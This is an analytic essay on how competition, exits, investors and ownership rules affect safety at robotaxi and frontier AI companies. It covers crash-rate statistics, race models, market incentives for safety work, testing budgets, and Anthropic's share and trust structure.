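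Waymo used to expand slowly. In 2018 it planned for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within about two years but fell far short, and Alphabet kept funding it anyway. Waymo now expands much faster. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it had opened to the public in 14 cities by September 2026. The next month it added almost 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Stumpf writes that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Its good safety record comes mostly from a smaller fleet in places it knew well, so that record is a weaker guide to how safe the next 16,000 cars will be.

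### Aurora and the meaning of zero crashes

Aurora, which bought Uber's unit, began driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025. By January 2026 it had driven 250,000 driverless miles without an incident, according to *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles, Eyes 200 Trucks for $80M Run*.

If crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in m miles is exp(−λm). This chance falls to 5 percent when λm is about 3. So after m miles without a crash, one can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below

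3 / m

For 250,000 miles, that is 12 crashes per million miles. The human drivers in the IIHS study had about four per million. A truck that crashed as often as those drivers would have a 36 percent chance of covering 250,000 miles without a crash. Highways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the right standard for Aurora is probably lower than four per million.

Aurora had reached 440,000 miles by June 2026. If those miles were also free of crashes, the upper limit on its crash rate would fall to 6.8 per million miles. Aurora would need about 740,000 crash-free miles to lower the limit to the human rate of four. Its record is what one would expect from a very safe truck, but an ordinary truck would also be quite likely to have it.

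#### The dispute with PACCAR

Aurora launched with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks PACCAR, which makes the Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks Aurora was using, asked Aurora to put an observer there. PACCAR was concerned about prototype parts in the trucks, according to the trade publication Trucking Dive. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* reports that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the observer was unnecessary but that Aurora would respect PACCAR's wishes.

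Aurora counts miles with an observer on board as driverless because, it says, the observer does not drive. But if the observer would grab the wheel in an emergency, those miles are weaker evidence of how well the truck would drive alone.

As a supplier, PACCAR could insist on more caution, which Aurora's shareholders had little reason to do. A crash would have damaged the reputation of its trucks, and it had less to gain than Aurora from a launch that looked complete. But a supplier loses this influence once the developer finds another supplier. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported that Aurora had arranged a fleet of trucks from International Motors that would run without an observer, and FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) describes their launch in July 2026. These trucks have newer hardware,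 which may have resolved PACCAR's concern. Aurora may also have found a manufacturer that asked for less. No public engineering report shows which explanation is right.

Aurora has less time than Waymo before it needs more money. It used $225 million of cash in the second quarter of 2026 and had nearly $1.2 billion left, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). At that rate the money would last about 16 months, until late 2027, but Aurora does not expect to generate cash until 2028. It plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. So it will probably have to raise money while expanding quickly, and investors will be looking at the number of trucks.

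### Tesla's monitors, missing narratives and mileage

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. Each carried a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). This was cautious, but it means the early rides were not comparable with Waymo's. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides with nobody in the front.

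In July 2026 Tesla told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if this meant no crashes at all, the limit of 3/m on the crash rate would be about eight per million miles. The claim may mean much less, because nobody outside Tesla knows which incidents the company considers notable.

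Tesla is also less open than Waymo about individual crashes. In 2025 it had NHTSA withhold the narratives of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could see that a car had hit something but not how. Waymo and Zoox allowed NHTSA to publish their narratives.

Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four further crash reports in July, one of them classed as a collision involving a remote operator. The newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts five cases in which remote operators intervened and argues that crashes are increasing faster than miles driven. Motorhead is a committed critic of Tesla, so the figures need checking, but the way Tesla publishes its mileage makes that hard.

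Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, reportedly crashed eight times in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but that count is hard to judge without mileage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that the industry had 5.4 reported incidents per million miles in 2025. Eight crashes would be about 1.5 times that rate if the Cybercabs had driven a million miles, and about 15 times if they had driven 100,000.

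Two complaints against Tesla are still unproven. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, Javier Medrano, a former manager in Tesla's vehicle testing programme, has sued the company for wrongful dismissal and alleges severe understaffing in Houston. A petitioner also sent NHTSA three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened a file in October 2026 to decide whether to investigate. The file lists no crashes or injuries.

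Tesla has not released the information needed to tell whether its robotaxis crash more often than Waymo's, and none of the evidence here shows that they do. Tesla's failure to release this information is reason enough to criticize its disclosure.

### Zoox, Baidu and Pony.ai

Zoox has been slow even though Amazon, one of the world's richest companies, owns it. It began free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, five years after Amazon bought it, and in San Francisco two months later. Its vehicle has no steering wheel, so Zoox needed further federal approval to charge for rides. In April 2025 one of its robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox paused its driverless operations, which Cruise's executives had refused to do, then updated the software, issued a recall and resumed. In December 2025 it recalled its software again because vehicles had crossed lane markings near junctions.

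IIHS counted ten police-reportable Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024, including those with a human supervisor aboard. It could not calculate a crash rate because Zoox did not supply its mileage. Zoox appears to have acted carefully after incidents, but its fleet was so small in 2025 that its slow expansion may have been due to manufacturing problems as much as caution.

Baidu's robotaxi service was about as large as Waymo's in late 2025. Baidu says its cars rarely have serious crashes, but China has no equivalent of NHTSA's public crash files that outsiders could use to check this. In August 2025, one of its robotaxis fell into a construction pit in Chongqing while carrying a passenger. The passenger was unhurt.

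Pony.ai tested cars in both California and China. In 2021 one of its driverless cars hit a road divider and a sign, and California suspended its driverless permit. The next year the state also withdrew its permit for testing with human drivers, because the company had failed to keep track of their driving records. Pony.ai kept growing in China and has since listed its shares in New York and Hong Kong. A regulator can push a developer out of one market without putting it out of business, so counting only American companies would overstate how well regulators remove careless developers by withdrawing permits.

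### The average crash rate with and without Cruise

An industry's average crash rate is each company's rate (r) multiplied by its share of the miles (s), added together:

R = s1·r1 + s2·r2 + …

An exit can therefore lower R even if no company becomes safer. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) gives the mileage and crash figures for San Francisco in the period before Cruise stopped operating. The mileage comes from reports to California's utilities commission, and the crash data come from state and federal files.

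| | Driverless miles | Share | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, September 2022 to August 2023 | 994,842 | 58% | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, March 2022 to August 2023 | 727,066 | 42% | 44 | 60.5 |
| Both | 1,721,908 | 100% | 58 | 33.7 |

Removing Cruise and leaving Waymo unchanged would lower the average by 58 percent, from 33.7 to 14.1 crashes per million miles. Human Uber drivers in the city had 15.5 crashes per million miles in 2020, although they probably left more minor crashes unreported.

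Chen and Shladover warn that the samples are too small to show whether either company was safer than a human driver. The difference between the two companies is less likely to be due to chance. Cruise's crash rate was between about 2.4 and 7.8 times Waymo's, accounting only for random variation. The difference may have other causes, since Cruise's figures start six months earlier and may include less mature software. Most of the crashes were minor, with injuries in two of Cruise's 44 and none of Waymo's.

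National data roughly support the same ranking. Jang's files for 2021 to 2024 contain 455 driverless crashes for Waymo and 121 for all other companies, most of them presumably Cruise's. Waymo drove about 50 million miles and Cruise about 5 million, so their rates come to about 9 and 24 crashes per million miles. When Cruise stopped, Waymo had driven about 7 million miles. Weighting the two rates by each company's miles at that point gives an average of about 15 with Cruise and 9 without it. Waymo did much of its driving in Phoenix, where human drivers also crash less often, so caution does not explain all of the gap.

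A proper comparison of the whole industry before and after Cruise's exit is not yet possible, because it would need regular mileage figures from Tesla and Zoox and a reporting rule that stayed the same. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* puts the industry's rate at 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Cruise's exit can't explain that fall, because it had no driverless service in either year. Some of the fall may reflect NHTSA's decision in 2025 to stop requiring reports of many trivial incidents.

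Tesla still has too few miles to change the average much. The 380,000 miles it announced in July equal about 0.4 percent of what Waymo drove in the first half of 2026. Even if Tesla's cars crashed ten times as often as Waymo's, they would raise the average by less than 4 percent. Tesla's effect could grow quickly if it expands as it hopes to.

### Whether the exits favoured cautious companies

When Cruise stopped, driverless miles shifted to more cautious operators, at least in San Francisco. But this doesn't show that exits generally remove careless developers. Starsky spent nearly two years on safety engineering, and Argo had a reputation for care, but both closed. Uber's unit changed owners after it had made its reforms. Cruise and TuSimple left after crashes and serious criticism of their conduct. Investors therefore don't seem to have chosen companies based on caution.

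Money is the most obvious of several other possible explanations for Waymo's survival. A rich backer seems to have been necessary for a robotaxi service, since few owners could have paid for 17 years of work. But it clearly wasn't sufficient, because General Motors left after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, and Ford and Volkswagen could have afforded to keep Argo.

An early start probably helped Waymo too. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, about four years before Cruise existed, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. A company in the lead can wait a few months with less risk of losing the market. In the earlier model, this is a low value of c, the rate at which rivals take sales. Waymo's caution may therefore be partly a result of its lead, which would also explain why it is expanding faster now that Tesla has entered the market.

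Permits have the best documented effect. California's suspension immediately ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco, while General Motors kept funding Cruise for another 14 months. The regulator acted over safety and disclosure concerns, so in this case the exit did favor more cautious companies. Permits can have this effect only where a state has the power to suspend them and uses it. Texas required no comparable permit when Tesla launched there in 2025.

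Luck certainly played some part, since Cruise's worst crash began when a human driver knocked a woman into the path of its car. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles by then and Waymo about 7 million. If any robotaxi company would have such a crash once every 10 million miles on average, there was roughly a one in five chance that Cruise would have at least one and Waymo none, so chance alone could easily explain the difference. But at that rate Waymo would have had about 26 such crashes since then, and it has had about three serious injury crashes of any kind. Waymo's software has since improved, which weakens this comparison a little. Luck also can't explain how Cruise dealt with its regulators after the crash.

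### Alphabet and Tesla as patient backers

Alphabet and Tesla have both funded self-driving technology for a decade or more and have missed their own targets by years. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in 2019 that the company would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither company's investors forced it to stop, so investor patience alone can't explain the differences between the two companies.

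Waymo adds laser sensors and radar to its cameras and removes the driver one area at a time. It says it prepares a safety case before releasing a new version of its system. It also publishes its mileage and a list of crashes that researchers can match to federal files. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, which are cheaper, and sells driver assistance to the public while it develops its robotaxi. Customers supervise the software, and their subscriptions bring in money before the software can drive alone.

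Waymo earns almost nothing from a system that still needs a driver, so delay is expensive, but a serious crash could also close its only business. Tesla can earn money from an unfinished system as long as its customers keep watching the road. By this reasoning, Tesla should be under less pressure to launch robotaxis early.

The pressure on Tesla comes from its shareholders' expectations. Much of its share price seems to depend on robotaxis and robots that it has yet to sell in large numbers, so a launch date affects the price immediately. Waymo is a small part of Alphabet, whose shareholders mostly care about advertising and cloud computing. In Stein's terms, Tesla's managers have more reason than Waymo's to care about today's share price, even though Tesla's shareholders have kept their shares for years.

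In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for Musk in which one milestone is a million robotaxis in commercial operation. Other milestones cover vehicle deliveries, software subscriptions, humanoid robots and profits, but none covers safety. The plan runs for up to ten years, so it rewards patience, but it also pays for what is easy to count, a kind of incentive that Holmström and Milgrom warned about.

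Nobody can say how much of the contrast comes from the backers, because there are only two companies and they also differ in their leaders and technology. Alphabet may also look more careful partly because Waymo's numbers are good enough to publish. If Waymo's crash rate rises as it adds cars, a better test will be whether it keeps publishing the figures and slows its expansion.

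## Whether fewer competitors means more caution

When Cruise stopped running driverless cars in San Francisco, the city's average crash rate for such cars fell because the company with the higher rate had left. An exit could also change how the remaining companies behave. With fewer rivals, they may feel able to wait, but they may also see a bigger market to win. Nobody seems to have measured this effect at AI companies, and it depends a good deal on the kind of competition.

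### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

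A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others are doing.

Suppose e is 0.5, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and everyone knows it. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so winning would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, half of the leader's 0.4, so the runner-up has no reason to try. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. The leader's safety is therefore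 the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to two teams and to five, with e set to 0.5. When µ is low, a team can easily make up for a lack of skill by taking risks.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
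| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Enmity between teams can matter as much as the number of teams. If two teams know each other's capabilities and µ is 1, doubling enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent, about the same increase as adding three teams.

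Today's developers are closest to the bottom row, because outsiders test and rank new models soon after release. In the model, more secrecy would often ease the pressure to race, but outsiders need information to check whether a developer is being careful. Armstrong and colleagues also accept that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach agreements.

#### Two close rivals and five unequal ones

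The percentages in the table are averages over many possible races. When all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader in any particular race considers only the runner-up's capability.

Suppose e is 0.5 and five teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk is 20 percent. If there are only two teams, at 0.95 and 0.90, the leader is 0.05 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the risk is 90 percent. Extra teams raise the average risk because they make a close runner-up more likely, but a team that is far behind does not add to the risk.

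The effect of an exit therefore depends on which team leaves. If the weakest of the five teams leaves, nothing changes. If the runner-up leaves, the leader can choose complete safety without falling behind. If the leader leaves, the next two teams are only 0.2 apart and the risk rises to 60 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which they consider the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. This works if the merger removes a team without making the others stronger. But if the teams at 0.6 and 0.4 combined their staff and computers and reached 0.95, the risk would rise from 20 to 90 percent even though the race had one team fewer.

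The model probably exaggerates the pressure on ordinary AI companies, because it has a single prize, while a real company that comes second can still earn billions. But it is too optimistic in another way, because its teams bear all the harm from any disaster they cause, while a real company may bear only a small part.

### Fewer rivals and a larger prize

The prize in the race model is always 1, but an exit may change what the survivors can win. The earlier illustration of a single launch allows for this. In that illustration, the developer launches when the probability of an accident has fallen to

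p* = ρV / ((k + ρ)ℓ)

V is the value of the launch, ℓ is what an accident would cost the developer, and k is the speed of safety work. The yearly cost of waiting, ρ, combines the interest rate, the funding hazard and c, the rate at which rivals take the market.

Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent, the funding hazard is 10 percent and c is 35 percent, so ρ is 0.5. With V at 10, ℓ at 20 and k at 1, the developer launches at a risk of 16.7 percent. If a rival then leaves and c falls to 5 percent, ρ falls to 0.2 and the developer waits about eight months longer, until the risk is 8.3 percent.

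But the departed rival's customers need another supplier. If they move to the survivor and double V to 20, p* returns to 16.7 percent, and the survivor is no more cautious than it was before the exit. If V more than doubles, the survivor takes more risk than before.

The new customers also give the survivor more to lose. If an accident would drive them away, ℓ rises from 20 to 30 and the developer launches at 11.1 percent. But once the last serious rival closes, the survivor gets the larger prize and customers can no longer punish it by leaving, because they have nowhere else to go.

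The benefit could also disappear if an exit persuades investors that the whole industry is hopeless, because the survivors' funding hazard may then rise by as much as c falls.

Waymo's faster expansion since Cruise stopped fits the idea of a larger prize, but it has other possible explanations.

Fewer developers may also mean fewer launches. If accidents are independent, five developers that each launch one product with a 16.7 percent risk of an accident have a 60 percent chance of at least one accident, while two developers have a 31 percent chance. The public would be safer with two developers, even though the risk of each launch is the same. That advantage would disappear if the two remaining developers released as many products as the five had.

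### Competition among companies that use a model

Many businesses don't train AI models themselves but pay for access to somebody else's. Competition among these businesses can encourage safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* analyses one provider whose model several firms use, for example travel agencies with a chatbot for customers. The chatbot may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which costs the agency money or damages its reputation. The companies make their decisions in this order:

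1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model. This helps every agency.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add. This helps only that agency.
4. The agencies compete for customers, each choosing how much to sell.

The agencies do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. A cartel would not count those sales as a gain, because another member loses them. For example, if five agencies offer close substitutes (0.8 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the training halves the avoidable accidents, the formulas imply about 1.9 times as much training as a cartel would choose.

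Adding competitors can also reduce safety. Each agency sells less in a crowded market, so it gains less from avoiding accidents. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five cuts the safety training behind each chatbot by about 20 percent, as long as the agencies still do some of it themselves. With enough agencies, the provider does all the safety training, because each improvement serves so many customers, and the total training behind each chatbot starts to rise again.

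The provider may collect too little safety data because bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the agencies. Suppose it captures half the benefit through a subscription, and the usefulness of its data grows with the square root of the amount. As long as the agencies still add training of their own, the provider will collect only about a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profits. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone. A legal minimum for the provider could help, though a very strict one might push it out of the market.

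In an appendix that extends the analysis to several providers, the number of providers affects the fees but not the amount of safety training. If that is right, the exit of a frontier AI developer would make AI more expensive for the agencies without changing how safe their chatbots are. But agencies that rely on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider earns a fee for doing the shared part.

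This analysis covers only ordinary errors, whose frequency falls predictably as training data grows. It leaves out catastrophes and assumes that AI doesn't allow one agency to drive the rest out of business. It also assumes that agencies lose something when accidents happen, so it doesn't cover harm to outsiders that is never traced to an agency.

### Testing budgets under market pressure

Frontier AI developers test models for more serious dangers, such as the ability to deceive their operators or help someone make a biological weapon. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) examines what happens when the budget for such tests shrinks.

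They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that evaluators report the highest level they detect, which can be below the true level but never above it. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, and a model is d points past a danger threshold, the chance that the evaluators haven't noticed is exp(−kd).

With the threshold at 5 and k at 0.5, the chance of missing the crossing is about 8 percent for a model at level 10. If nobody pays for good tests of dangers above level 6, so that k drops to 0.1 from there on, the chance rises to about 41 percent.

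In the simulation of market pressure, developers start with generous testing budgets and cut them as the rewards for speed increase. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for some time. Then the models outgrow the tests, and the estimates fall far behind the actual danger at about the point where it crosses the threshold. A run of accurate results could therefore reassure people just before the results become unreliable.

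Bova and colleagues assume that the budget shrinks, partly on the basis of race models, including that of Armstrong and colleagues. Their simulation therefore shows what the cuts would do but is not separate evidence that competition causes them. It also gives no reason to think that an exit would restore the budget. A developer that expects its one remaining rival to release a model in March has much the same deadline as it would with four rivals.

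### Easier to watch, worse when they fail

Safety researchers argue that government inspectors could watch a few developers more easily than many, and hope that a responsible monopolist would give society more time to understand the technology. Vipra and Korinek (2023) report these views in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They also point out that a monopolist normally charges more and sells less, which might be desirable if the product harms people who don't buy it.

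Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI developers. A state could probably find enough qualified people to monitor a handful of companies, but it would have much more trouble monitoring developers abroad or models that people have already downloaded.

The drawback of having fewer competitors is that each fault affects more users. If five models each serve a fifth of all users, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious fault in a given year, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 1 in 100,000. If everyone uses a single model with the same 10 percent chance, the chance that everyone is affected is 1 in 10. On average, a tenth of users are affected in both cases, but with five models most users still have a working alternative when something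 goes wrong.

A dominant model poses dangers besides errors. Vipra and Korinek note that an attacker could tamper with its training data, or that its developer could cut off the businesses built on it. Stathopoulos and Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, advise organisations to take their dependence on a provider into account when choosing a model. A business that does this by keeping a second supplier ready protects itself and also helps keep that supplier in business.

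Vipra and Korinek doubt that market concentration would slow AI development. A few developers with monopoly profits could afford bigger models, get chips and staff on better terms, and spend more on lobbying for rules that suit them. They propose keeping the market open to new entrants and regulating the leading developers somewhat like electricity or water companies, with required standards of safety and reliability.

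American nuclear power offers some support for this approach, although the inference is from another industry. Fewer companies came to own the reactors Hausman studied, and the reactors did not become less safe, but federal inspectors stayed on site. Frontier AI developers have no equivalent inspectors, and Bengio and colleagues observe that most of these developers' risk management is still voluntary.

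### Agreements to slow down

Developers might also find it easier to agree on a slower pace when there are fewer of them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the three companies had by then been working together on safety for several weeks.

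Economists' usual test of whether a cartel will last can be applied to such an agreement. Suppose n equal developers share a market worth 1 a year. A developer that breaks the agreement takes the whole market for one year and gets nothing afterwards, while one that keeps it earns 1/n every year. If future profits lose half their value with each year of delay, two developers will keep the agreement but three will not. If they lose a tenth, as many as ten will.

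In theory, patient investors can make up for a larger number of competitors. Five developers with patient backers may keep an agreement that three developers short of money would break.

The example assumes that everyone notices a breach. A developer could train a stronger model in secret, and its rivals might learn of it only when it went on sale. The agreement would probably need inspectors, or at least a reliable count of the computing power each company uses.

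Competition law is another obstacle, since companies that agree to delay their products might also be protecting their profits. Yildirim writes that the companies' worries about antitrust law have made many people suspect ulterior motives. Amodei asked the American government to mediate or at least enable such cooperation. Three years earlier, Vipra and Korinek had suggested that competition authorities spell out which safety agreements they would allow. That would help honest companies, but officials would still have to judge whether a particular delay made anyone safer.

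### The number and ownership of frontier AI developers

There is no agreed list of frontier AI developers. The twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025 are a rough guide, though such a count can include companies well behind the leaders and miss strong developers without a policy. The table covers ten prominent developers in the United States and China. Most ownership details come from company announcements and press coverage.

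| Developer | Owner or main backers | Change since the start of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public shareholders, Amazon and Google | Listed its shares in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation, Microsoft and other investors | Reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Formed in 2023 from two of Alphabet's AI units |
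| Meta | Public shareholders | None |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | SpaceX | Founded in 2023, bought in February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | None |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | Founded in 2023 |
| Moonshot AI | Venture funds and Chinese technology companies | Founded in 2023 |
| Z.ai | Public shareholders | Listed its shares in January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Public shareholders | Listed its shares in January 2026 |

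By this count the field is not consolidating. Inflection and Adept stopped competing at the frontier after their licence-and-hire deals, and xAI lost its independence. But xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were all founded after the start of 2023. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards a natural monopoly, because training costs a lot and serving another customer costs little. That has not happened so far, perhaps because many rich companies and investors have been willing to pay for training. They also expected fierce competition just behind the frontier, and that prediction has been more accurate.

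SpaceX's purchase of xAI shows why counting companies can mislead. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Elon Musk ran both companies, so xAI kept the same boss but gained a richer owner. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reports that SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public. xAI's results had been mixed, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) presents the merger as a way to strengthen it against the leaders. In the race model, a merger that brings a weaker team closer to the front raises the risk.

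SpaceX renamed its AI business five months after the merger (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In August it expanded further in AI by completing a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). In the supply chain analysis, Cursor is more like the travel agencies than the provider. A provider that owns such a firm gets the whole benefit when its safety training reduces that firm's accidents, so it has more reason to do the training. But it also has a reason to favour its own firm over others that rely on its model, which is why Vipra and Korinek want regulators to examine such purchases closely.

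New companies also keep appearing. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to speed up science with AI. The company may never train general-purpose models, but the sum suggests that investors do not consider the field closed to newcomers.

Chinese developers make entry cheaper by publishing their models' weights. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* reports that Cognition, which took over what was left of Windsurf, built its SWE-2.1 coding model on one from Moonshot AI. A company can compete in coding tools without paying to train a large model from scratch. This works against concentration, but many products may then inherit the same fault from one Chinese model.

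The gap between the leading developers has probably narrowed, even as the number of developers has held up. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* in late November, described Anthropic and OpenAI as "neck and neck", and Google is not far behind. If the race model is a fair guide, this closeness is more worrying than the number of companies, and it would change little if a developer in sixth or seventh place left.

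A leader's exit might not help much either, because the next company would be close behind. The best open-weight models trail the strongest American ones by some months. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to slow down together, developers outside the agreement would probably catch up in about that time. The three companies would then have to bring those developers into the agreement, persuade governments to restrain them, or start racing again.

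## Ownership rules that limit investors' power over AI companies

Slowing AI development would reduce sales at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so their investors might try to prevent it. But the ownership rules at all three companies give most investors few votes or none. Those rules could stop impatient shareholders from overturning a cautious decision, but they would make a careless decision equally hard to overturn.

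### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Its duty as a public benefit corporation extends to the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before first selling shares to the public.

That duty does little by itself. Directors who have to balance several interests can defend almost any decision. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balance, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground. Anthropic can also rewrite its purpose. In its 2021 charter, it promised AI for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement, while in later versions it promised AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026).

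The distribution of votes matters more. Anthropic has five classes of share.

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
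| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the other three directors. If every Class A share opposed the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Their real margin is wider because each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together, the seven founders' Class A shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. Issuing more shares cannot dilute the founders' special share.

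Anthropic's founders needed supervoting power because they had sold most of the company to pay for computing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the change was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Existing shareholders had to approve it, so they agreed to give up power they could have kept.

Anthropic's founders can't choose the whole board. A trust of up to five people with no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors. A board can dismiss a chief executive, so the trustees could in principle remove Dario Amodei by electing directors willing to do it.

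The trustees would find it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the executives, perhaps within days. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final decision on such a release.

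The trust can also lose power by leaving its board seats empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that in early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties.

### How these powers could end

The founders' share disappears if the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to donate 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. Doing so would not reduce their say over the controlling vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the founders' share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

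According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' share ends. A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the board.

The trust's share has no end date, but it may not be permanent. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. The charter that loops examined allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary share only if the trust agreed, so loops inferred that any way to bypass the trust must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret.

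The listing added another way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can do so together. The employees' votes could therefore matter a great deal in a serious dispute. Many employees presumably joined because they worry about AI, which might make them a useful check on the founders, but they also own shares and work for the founders.

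Trustees choose their own successors for renewable one-year terms, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq allows this because it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from its usual independence rule. The notice gives the founders an early chance to object, but not a veto.

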